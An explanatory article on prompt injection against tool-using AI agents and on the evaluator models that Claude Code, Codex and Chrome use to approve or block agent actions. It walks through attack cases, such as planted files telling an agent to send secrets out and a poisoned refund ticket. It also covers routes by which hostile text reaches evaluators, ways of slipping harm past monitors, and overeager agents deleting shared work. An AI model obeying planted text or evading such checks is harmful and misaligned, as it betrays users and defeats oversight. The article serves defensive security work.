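# Prompt injection in AI systems where one component checks another's actions

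## What is prompt injection, and why does one AI check another's actions?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model reads and follows as though it came from someone with authority over the software. The name dates from 2022. By December 2025, the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of such software should consider. That month, David C explained the problem for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

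Prompt injection does the most harm when the target is an agent, a language model that uses tools to run commands, send messages or browse the web. Planted text can make an agent delete files or send money, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Developers have therefore begun to put a second component, often another language model, between the agent and its tools to approve or block the actions the agent proposes.

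### A shopping errand

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent in Google's Chrome browser to find a T-shirt and put it in the cart. The agent reads the shop's page and proposes a step, such as clicking the "add to cart" button. This proposal is a tool call, a request to take one action with specific arguments (here, which button on which page). Before the browser clicks anything, a separate model compares the proposal with what the user asked for. If the model approves, the browser clicks the button, and the agent reads the updated page and proposes the next step. If the model rejects the proposal, the agent has to replan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

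The component that approves or blocks an action is the evaluator, which makers also call a guardrail, classifier, reviewer or critic. It is added to a simpler agent design. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks that simpler design into six steps. The agent receives its instructions, may look something up in a database, may reason about a plan, and generates a tool call. Other software executes the call, and the result goes into the agent's working memory. The loop then starts again. None of these steps checks the call, so the evaluator is added between generating it and executing it.

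Outsiders can influence an agent through the results its tool calls return. For example, a shop's page may include customer reviews, which anyone can write. If a review contains an instruction meant for agents, the agent reads it along with the price and sizes, and its next tool call may serve the reviewer instead of the shopper. Reviews are untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have created. Parker also lists malicious sites and third-party material embedded in legitimate sites, and says the possible consequences include unwanted payments and leaked data.

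NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions that compete with those of the application's designer, for instance to extract private information the designer gave the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't interact with the application but controls something it will read, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in their CV. The recruiter's scoring model reads the instruction, and the candidate gets an interview.

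Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that once an AI system can use tools, prompt injection becomes a problem of authorization rather than content. Whether a text looks malicious matters less than whether its writer had any right to cause the resulting action.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

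A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The operator's rules, the user's request and the shop's page are all part of that sequence. Labels mark where each begins, and makers train their models to give text under some labels more weight than text under others. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design prevents words labelled as a web page from steering the output the way a user's words do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and warnings as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

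In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how weak the labels are inside models. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the probes to text whose style and label disagreed. Text that read like a user's message but was labeled as tool output should have scored near zero as user text, but in three of the models it scored between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but the researchers could measure the confusion before the model produced any output.

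Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Early web applications built each query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who typed database syntax into a form could have the database run it. The solution was the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The program first defines the query with placeholders (find the customer whose name is *blank*), then supplies the visitor's input separately. Because the query's structure is already set, the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up.

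Narisetty and colleagues explain why putting untrusted text in a placeholder works for SQL queries but not for prompts. A SQL parser uses the language's grammar to tell commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Even if a prompt puts a label around a web page, the model processes the text inside it the same way it processes everything else.

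A second difference is that an agent often needs to change course because of something it has read, while a value in a database query never needs to change the query. For example, the agent may need to follow build instructions in a configuration file, or the user may have asked it to choose its next step based on what a page shows. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress this kind of input, but fail on tasks that depend on it. Even a perfect separation of instructions and data would therefore prevent some legitimate uses of the agent.

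David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to compare it to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with fewer privileges gets a privileged program to act on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so the sensible aim is to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. This is a judgement rather than a proof, and some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into models. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes one method, ASIDE, in which the application marks which tokens are data and the model represents those tokens differently from the start. The company calls it promising but not yet perfect. It needs extra training, and nobody has shown that it gives the guarantee that prepared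 statements give against SQL injection.

### Approval fatigue

The first safeguard on agents was human approval, where the agent paused before a risky tool call and asked its user to approve or refuse it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. It described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

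Neither number alone shows carelessness, because most of what a programming agent proposes is harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, and nobody takes that as a sign of fatigue. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern routine commands, but contrasts them with the agent's plans, 39% of which users reject. The contrast is suggestive, but people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

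Users' settings are harder to explain away. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed commands to the operating system). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole programming-language interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits at OpenAI. Some users gave the agent full access, some wrote over-broad rules, and others approved commands they did not understand.

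In practice, the alternative to an automated evaluator is therefore a tired person or nobody. Anthropic made a similar point in March, when it said its evaluator is a substantial improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each one carefully.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent should not check itself because training has optimised it to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate evaluator only has to make the approval decision, and engineers can test and adjust it separately from the agent.

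Stopping attackers was one reason for building these evaluators, but not the main one. Anthropic lists four causes of a dangerous action: an agent that oversteps in its eagerness to help, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. It tuned its evaluator to catch overeagerness and mistakes because it had recorded examples of both, such as an agent that deleted shared branches of a code repository after a vague request to tidy up. The company argues that blocking the action works whatever the cause. That is fair when the action looks dangerous, but an attacker, unlike an agent making a mistake, may choose an action because it looks harmless.

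### Rules, classifiers and models that reason

Evaluators come in three kinds, and products usually combine them.

A fixed rule is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software enforces it with the same result every time. For example, Chrome's agent must ask the user before it opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. Text on a web page cannot remove a site from that list. But a fixed rule covers only the cases its writer foresaw, and the software enforcing it cannot determine whether the user meant to delete a particular file.

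Trained classifiers learn from examples to sort inputs into categories such as "injection attempt" and "ordinary content". They are fast enough to run constantly, and Chrome runs one on every page its agent sees. They are less reliable on inputs unlike those examples, and Parker concedes that the Chrome classifier cannot flag everything.

A reasoning evaluator is a language model that reads the user's request and the proposed tool call and works out whether the request authorises the call. Only this kind of evaluator can judge whether a request to tidy up old branches covers branches that colleagues share. It is slower and more expensive, and its verdicts are not guaranteed to be consistent. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as giving up determinism for expressivity. The distinction between classifier and reasoner is not always clear. Claude Code first has a language model answer only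 yes or no, then has the same model reason at length about the calls it flagged.

### The evaluator can be misled too

A reasoning evaluator is a language model, so, like the agent, it lacks a firm boundary between instructions and data. Red Hat asks why an attacker who can trick the underlying model couldn't also trick the one above it. NIST adds that detection systems' failures may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. An evaluator that shares the agent's blind spots will tend to be wrong when the agent is wrong, which is when the check is needed.

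Developers respond that an evaluator need not read everything the agent reads. An instruction in a product review cannot directly influence a model that never sees the review, and both Google and Anthropic keep such raw content away from the model that judges actions. This helps, but the agent has still read the review and writes the tool call that the evaluator judges, so an outsider's text can reach the evaluator indirectly. Withholding context also prevents the evaluator from checking some things, such as whether the job number in a command came from a real search or was made up. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's own testers found cases in which its reviewer "could be misled into approving commands".

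### What a wrong verdict can cause

An evaluator's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. This rate alone is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because the damage from a wrong verdict depends on the rest of the system. An assessment should therefore cover the agent, evaluator, tools, permissions and settings together as they run.

How much harm an attack can do depends on the model's permissions. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. On the shopping errand, one mistaken approval might put the wrong shirt in a cart if the browser isn't signed in to any accounts, but it could do much more harm if the browser is signed in to the user's email and bank.

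Settings determine whether an action reaches the evaluator. OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network and programs an agent can reach. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Only the sandbox restricted the 9,280 actions, so the reviewer's accuracy made no difference to them. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, notes that there is nothing to review when the approval setting is "never". Claude Code's standing rules also apply before its evaluator does. Anthropic suspends the broadest of these rules while the evaluator is in use, but admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

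When one agent delegates part of a job to another, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so an evaluator watching only the second agent can mistake the task for one the user authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the evaluator can still compare it with what the user said. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, because that agent may have read something hostile in the meantime. If this second check finds a problem, it doesn't block the results but attaches a warning to them, and what happens next depends on how the first agent treats that warning.

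## What do the evaluators now in use get to read?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described the evaluator in one of their products. Anthropic's checks Claude Code, OpenAI's checks its programming agent, Codex, and Google's checks the agent in Chrome. All three are language models, but the companies give them different things to read. OpenAI's reviewer can read text from the file or web page that the agent has just read. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. Google's critic gets little more than a description of the agent's next step.

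### Claude Code

Claude Code uses its evaluator in a setting called auto mode. As of November 2026, most interactive sessions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. Scripted runs, which run without a user present, normally start with it off.

The first check comes before the agent proposes anything. When a tool returns a file, a web page or the output of a command, a scanner looks for text that seems designed to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The scanner leaves the content in place, so the agent still reads the planted text.

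Claude Code sorts each action the agent proposes into one of three tiers, which Anthropic described in March. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, and so does anything the user's rules allow. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and requests to start other agents.

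Claude Code sends edits to protected files, such as its own settings and the scripts that run whenever a shell opens, to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. In an optional feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs instead of reviewing each call separately. A user's narrow rule can also let a command skip the classifier when it has a destructive argument that the user didn't foresee. Anthropic's settings reference describes an option that prevents most such cases by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier.

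In March, Anthropic said the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, including the short descriptions attached to its calls, and everything the tools returned. The list in the current documentation leaves out read-only lookups and adds CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also reads.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept it. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them.

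The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. On a slower second pass, it reads the same material and can reverse a block. In Anthropic's March tests, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

The classifier's rules are in ordinary English, and customers can add their own. Hard rules block an action whatever the user has said. Soft rules block it unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a code repository's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier is also instructed to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script, because writing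 it was a tool call.

Anthropic changes the default rules over time, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. In March, for example, the rules blocked the agent from pushing code straight to a repository's main branch, but now they allow it.

When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, Claude Code's classifier judges the task before the subagent starts, judges each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules, and reviews the work at the end. In March the final review covered the subagent's actions. It now also covers the subagent's written report, even though Anthropic removes this kind of agent prose when the classifier judges ordinary actions. The exception is justified because the main agent would otherwise read the report unchecked. But if the subagent repeats an outsider's words in its report, those words now reach the classifier. If the classifier is unavailable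 for the final review, the report arrives with a note to verify the work.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back on the model running the agent, which makes the classifier and the agent more likely to share blind spots. In many sessions, Claude Code no longer sends the classifier a separate request, and Anthropic's servers review the actions while handling the agent's own requests. Anthropic's documentation lists what the classifier reads when Claude Code sends a separate request, but it has no such list for server-side review, so customers who use server-side review can't assume that the evaluator never reads tool results.

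### Codex

Inside its sandbox, Codex can read files, edit its workspace and run routine commands without review. The Auto-review setting sends requests to go beyond the sandbox to a second Codex agent instead of a person. OpenAI lists the cases:

- a command that needs wider permissions
- a network connection that the sandbox blocks
- a file edit outside the permitted directories
- a call to an outside tool that requires approval
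- a browser visit to a new site

If the agent wants to operate a desktop application, the request still goes to the user.

The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex receives the exact request and a compact transcript of the session. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the agent's hidden reasoning from the evaluator, but they treat the agent's visible messages and tool outputs differently. OpenAI doesn't explain in its documentation how Codex decides which outputs are relevant. This matters because the reviewer may never consider an output that the transcript omits.

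OpenAI's reviewer can also make read-only lookups before it decides, although OpenAI says it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier has to decide from the material Claude Code sends it. A lookup can resolve a doubt about what a command would do, but it may also bring in more text that an outsider wrote.

The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. OpenAI (2026) says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and even high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy with the Codex source code, and companies can replace the part that describes their own circumstances.

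The reviewing model is harder to identify. Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, reports that the reviewer's name in the Codex code changed from GPT-5.4 to "codex-auto-review" on 16 April, and he takes the new name to refer to a purpose-built model. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. The new name may be a label that lets OpenAI switch models without changing the software. In either case, a security team can't tell from the name which model made a decision.

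Auto-review is also optional, and OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, says desktop users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Selecting it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. A company using Codex may therefore have no automated evaluator running, while a company using Claude Code probably has one unless somebody turned it off.

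### Chrome

Chrome's evaluator, the User Alignment Critic, reads the least. The agent's planning model reads a page and proposes a step, and the critic judges each proposal. Parker says the critic sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same restriction in August. A variant of the critic judges whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent opens it.

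Neither Google post lists what the metadata includes. It might include the type of action, the site and the part of the page the action would affect. Even these could contain an outsider's words, because site owners choose their own addresses and button labels. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic "directly", which doesn't rule out indirect influence through the planning model or the metadata.

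A separate classifier does read the pages. It runs while the planning model is working and can stop actions based on a page if it classifies the page as deliberately targeting the agent. This is a stronger safeguard than Claude Code's scanner, which adds a warning and relies on the agent to act on it. In both products, the component that scans untrusted content cannot approve actions. If an attacker gets hostile text past the scanner, the resulting action still needs the evaluator's approval unless it is exempt from review.

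### One attack on three designs

In an example from Anthropic's March post, a file contains an instruction for the agent to send a project's secrets to an outside web address. The secrets are in a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Suppose the user has only asked the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads the planted instruction and tries to comply.

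In Claude Code, the agent can read the file without the classifier's approval, because reading changes nothing. The scanner might not notice the instruction. When the agent tries to send the secrets, the classifier receives the user's request, the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier commands and the new command with its destination. It doesn't receive the planted file. Anthropic argues that the classifier doesn't need the file, because nothing the user said calls for sending secrets to that address. By August, Anthropic had also added a hard rule against sending secrets to outsiders, so a user who wanted to do this would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

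This judgement can be harder than the example suggests, because programs regularly send credentials to log in to services. Anthropic's default rules allow the agent to send a credential to the service it is for. The classifier therefore has to decide whether an address belongs to that service, and it may have little evidence besides the address itself and the customer's list of trusted services.

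In Codex, the agent can also read the planted file without review. Sending the secrets requires network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so the agent has to request approval. The reviewer gets the request, the user's messages and probably the planted text, as a relevant tool output. With that text, it can recognise that the instruction to send the secrets came from the file and not from the user. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer should block actions that follow instructions from untrusted content against the user's own instructions, which is much easier when it can read that content. But this also exposes the reviewer to the attacker's text. If an administrator had already allowed connections to that address, the request wouldn't go to the reviewer.

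Chrome's agent works on websites, so the closest equivalent is a page that asks it to copy private information from one site into a form on another. The critic would compare a description of the proposed step with the user's goal, without reading the page's instruction. If the user had asked for a T-shirt, sending account details to an unrelated site should fail that comparison. The check would be harder if the user had asked the agent to fill in forms, because the critic might need to know what the agent was about to type. Parker doesn't say whether the metadata includes this.

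| What the evaluator has | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the stated goal |
| The planted instruction | No | Probably | No |
| The agent's explanation | No | Yes, if the agent showed it to the user | Not stated |
| The destination | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The data to be sent | As far as the command shows it | As far as the request, transcript or a lookup shows it | Not stated |

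The Claude Code column describes the requests that Claude Code sends itself, not server-side review.

### Context helps the evaluator and exposes it

All three evaluators ought to block the action in Anthropic's example, because sending secrets to a stranger looks wrong regardless of what prompted it. What an evaluator reads matters more when the action looks ordinary. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

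An evaluator that sees only the user's message and the delete command can't tell who owns the job. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the deletion, which protects other people's work but also stops the agent when it has found the right job. An evaluator that could also read the search results might be able to check the owner. But if other people on the cluster can name their own jobs, they could put text in those results for the evaluator to read.

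Anthropic tried other combinations before settling on its design. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and tool results, it performed worse on a test set of 52 real actions in which an overeager agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the classifier handles a short transcript better, and that a short transcript gives the agent fewer chances to influence the verdict with its own account. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't read the requests.

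This is limited evidence that extra context can hurt. With 52 actions, one changed verdict moves the miss rate by about two percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't say how large the drop was. It reports the effect of messages and tool results together, so either could have caused the drop. The test also concerned overeager agents rather than attackers. Anthropic's case for withholding tool results as a defence against prompt injection is mainly the design argument that hostile text can't directly manipulate a model that never reads it.

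The result also doesn't show that OpenAI made the wrong choice, since its reviewer uses a different model and different instructions. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions, so a stronger model might benefit from a transcript that misled a weaker one. They also warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intent, because such an agent may write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic similarly sees its own classifier as a complement to monitoring the agent's reasoning, which might reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action.

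Since March, Anthropic has also given its classifier more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public, the state of its files and rules for handling sensitive data. This was its main response to a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier. After this change, the classifier missed fewer attacks, even among those Anthropic had never seen.

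This is consistent with the March result because the context comes from a different source. For example, before a command that could discard unfinished work, Claude Code checks the repository and reports to the classifier whether there are changes that version control hasn't recorded. An outsider who can alter the repository might change that report, but can't use it to send the classifier an argument.

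Anthropic's rules can also make the agent put missing information into the command itself. The classifier blocks some forced deletions when the command refers to its target by a variable whose definition the classifier hasn't seen. The agent can retry with the exact path written out, so the classifier can judge the deletion without reading any tool output.

Text from the user's side can also include an outsider's words. When people paste emails or error logs into a message, the pasted text arrives as part of the user's message. CLAUDE.md raises a similar problem. Anthropic prevents the classifier from taking its settings from files in a repository, because whoever supplied the repository could otherwise add exceptions to the rules. But the classifier does read a project's CLAUDE.md, which can also be in the repository. A team that accepts outside contributions should therefore review changes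 to that file as carefully as changes to its security settings.

Customers can create another route for injected text to reach the classifier. Claude Code lets them attach notes to tool results, and the classifier reads these notes as information from the application. A note that reports a fact the customer's software has checked adds useful context at little risk, but one that copies text from a web page restores the exposure that Anthropic removed.

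The evaluator can also lose information it needs. Claude Code shortens long sessions, which can remove a user's earlier instruction not to push code. The classifier rereads the transcript for each check, so it then has no record of that limit. For any limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces.

### After a denial

In all three products, a denial goes back to the agent so it can try something else. Claude Code usually tells the agent which rule it broke and instructs it not to work around the block. Codex passes on the reviewer's rationale and tells the agent to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Chrome's critic gives feedback to the planning model, though Parker doesn't say how many failures occur before control returns to the user.

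This feedback makes mistaken denials less disruptive. Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. But the feedback could also help an agent under an attacker's influence adjust its next attempt. OpenAI monitors for agents that try to game the reviewer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic limit repeated denials.

Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, and customers can't change these numbers. It then asks the user to approve actions and resumes auto mode once they approve one. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews of that turn. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action, while the longer counts catch an agent whose blocked attempts are mixed in with approved actions.

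After three blocks, Claude Code falls back to asking the user for approval, but users generally approve nearly every prompt. They may read this one more carefully because it is unusual, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they do.

Users can overrule some denials. In Claude Code, they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite, and this approval normally covers one action. In Codex, they can select a denied action from a list and allow one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

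Sometimes the evaluator gives no verdict, for instance because a request fails. Claude Code then blocks the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Unattended runs have no user to take over. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the denial limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing a long job to a few mistaken blocks, but it also lets a compromised agent keep trying after it reaches the limit, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

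## What can an attacker reach, and what kinds of failure follow?

Whether a defence works depends partly on what its designers assume an attacker can do. Security researchers record these assumptions in a threat model, which lists what needs protecting, which inputs the system trusts, and what the attacker controls and knows. Narisetty and colleagues observe that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. Their own threat model follows the one used in most recent work on agents.

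### The threat model

The main things to protect are integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means outsiders can't cause consequential actions, such as payments, deletions or sent messages. Confidentiality means they can't obtain the data an agent can reach, such as customer records, private documents and the operator's instructions. Some researchers add availability, meaning the system keeps working under attack, but few study it. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 covered attacks on integrity, 4 on confidentiality and 2 on availability.

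Narisetty and colleagues trust the operator's instructions and, with a caveat, whatever the user types. They treat everything else as untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, the agent's stored memories and the output of other agents. Wang and colleagues put the databases an agent searches and its model's training data in a middle category, because most papers trust them but some attacks begin there. Whether a text can be trusted depends on who could have written it, not on which tool delivered it. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about tool calls, notes that a trusted search tool can still return an attacker's words.

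In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the attacker "controls content, not code". They can write a web page, a support ticket or a product description, but they can't alter the agent's software, its tools or the rules that govern them. They want the agent to call a tool with arguments they have chosen, such as a refund to their own account. The paper assumes that injection sometimes succeeds, and examines whether the surrounding software then executes the call. This assumption is a useful starting point for composed systems, since the evaluator only matters once the agent has proposed something it shouldn't.

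Researchers differ more on what the attacker knows. Narisetty and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the whole design, including the defence, and adjusts to it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, assume an attacker who doesn't know the evaluator's instructions or the user's task and sees only outward signs, such as how long a request takes. The assumption that the attacker knows the design is already partly true for products now in use, because OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a command that prints the classifier's default rules.

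The newest threat model, in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), is also the most pessimistic. The attacker decides which texts the language model mistakes for instructions and when it obeys them, and also sees which calls the monitor allows. Any guarantee that holds under these assumptions doesn't depend on the agent resisting injected instructions.

All these threat models assume that the attacker can't reach the enforcement software. In *Agenra*, for example, the agent can request actions but can't change the policy or issue approvals, and nobody can modify the monitor or the path from its decision to the tool. This assumption doesn't hold automatically, because agents can edit files and settings are often stored in files. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a case in which text in a source file led an agent to change a setting, which let a command run that the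 monitor would otherwise have denied. The remedy is to keep the configuration where the agent can't write to it. Claude Code normally sends edits to its own settings to the classifier, which is weaker protection because the classifier can approve them, except in sessions started with Claude Code's restricted option.

Attacks that come through the user's own messages are harder to engineer away. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, pointed out that someone can trick a user into pasting untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the trust labels are then wrong from the start, and the mistake carries through to every later check that relies on them. They found that none of the systems they surveyed properly specified how to assign labels at real boundaries, such as where one agent's output becomes another's input. One of those systems, FIDES, treats unlabeled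 data as trusted. Pasted text is especially risky for an evaluator that treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, because it may mistake a stranger's sentence for the user's permission.

### How outside text reaches an evaluator

Published work describes four routes. The simplest is content that the evaluator reads for itself. If it receives web pages, files or tool outputs, as OpenAI's reviewer does, it reads the attacker's words as the attacker wrote them. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested whether labelling text as tool output protects models acting as judges. They presented the text to be judged as the result of a tool call, the kind of input that makers tell their models to trust least, and attacked seven models on three judging tasks. The label didn't reliably help any model, and it typically raised the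 attack success rate when the models had to mark answers to maths problems right or wrong. These judges graded answers, not tool calls, so the results may not carry over to evaluators, but there is little evidence that a "tool output" label would protect an evaluator.

Outside text can also reach an evaluator through the agent, which may quote or paraphrase a page it has just read when explaining its next step. Anthropic reduces this exposure by withholding the agent's prose from the evaluator. OpenAI's reviewer remains exposed because it reads the agent's visible messages.

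The proposed action is a third route, and designers can't close it by withholding text, because the evaluator has to judge the action. A tool call contains file names, addresses and sometimes whole messages, which the agent often takes from something it has read. Frequently the task requires this, as when a user asks the agent to forward an email and wants the sender's words in the call.

Finally, an evaluator may mistake messages from other agents for the user's. In recent versions of Claude Code, the classifier checks delegated tasks and also reviews each message one agent sends another before it is delivered. Anthropic says that by default the classifier allows messages between agents working together in the same session, so this review presumably stops only messages that break some other rule.

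### A dangerous action approved

An evaluator judges from incomplete evidence and may weigh that evidence badly. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but had accepted too weak a sign that the user had agreed. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier accepted the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

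Those agents were overeager and not under attack. With an injected instruction, the evaluator can make the wrong decision without misjudging anything it was shown. Suppose a support worker asks an agent to pay the refund requested in a customer's ticket. An attacker wrote the ticket, and after reading it, the agent proposes a refund to the attacker's account. The evaluator sees only the worker's request and the proposed call. The worker did ask for a refund, and the evaluator has nothing to compare the account number against, so approving the call is reasonable on that evidence. The ticket couldn't manipulate the evaluator, which never read it, but the attacker still chose the account that receives the money.

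The main limit on protecting an evaluator by hiding hostile text from it is that the agent has still read the text, and a hijacked agent can do harm whenever the harmful call looks like something the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent might also get past the classifier, and gives this as the reason for scanning tool results before the agent reads them. In the refund example, an evaluator with access to the customer's account record could notice the mismatch if the attacker couldn't write to that record.

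Fixed rules have a similar weakness. *Agenra* describes a compromised company directory that returns the wrong address. The rule "send only to addresses from the directory" then allows the message to go to the wrong recipient, even though the software enforces the rule correctly.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a small open model, with no defence, on three groups of tasks in which an attacker had planted text in the tool results. The attack success rate was 58% on workplace chat tasks, 19% on banking tasks and zero on calendar and email tasks. In a representative calendar task, the agent read the planted instruction but only answered the user's question. The researchers' explanation is that the chat and banking tasks already required the agent to act, so it could carry out the attacker's action along with the user's. The test covered only one weak model and eight user tasks per group, but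 if stronger agents behave similarly, injection works best on tasks where an evaluator already expects a consequential tool call.

Some tasks can't avoid this exposure, because the user wants what happens to depend on an outsider's text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent told to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to confirm, which brings back approval fatigue. They say the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which of these tasks can be made safe.

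A security team looking at the records afterwards would see an ordinary approval. What else the team could learn depends on the product. OpenAI's reviewer returns a rationale with its decision, and OpenAI says Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's machine by default. Most actions that reach Claude Code's classifier are approved by a quick yes-or-no check with no written reasoning, so there may be no explanation to examine.

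### Harm that lies in the sequence

An action that is harmless alone can be harmful because of what came before it. Publishing a report is routine unless the report contains a confidential file the agent read an hour earlier. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues more generally that a harmful aim can be divided into steps that each look plausible. The evidence may be spread across earlier requests, tool outputs and changes the agent has already made. An evaluator without this history can judge each step correctly and still miss the harm.

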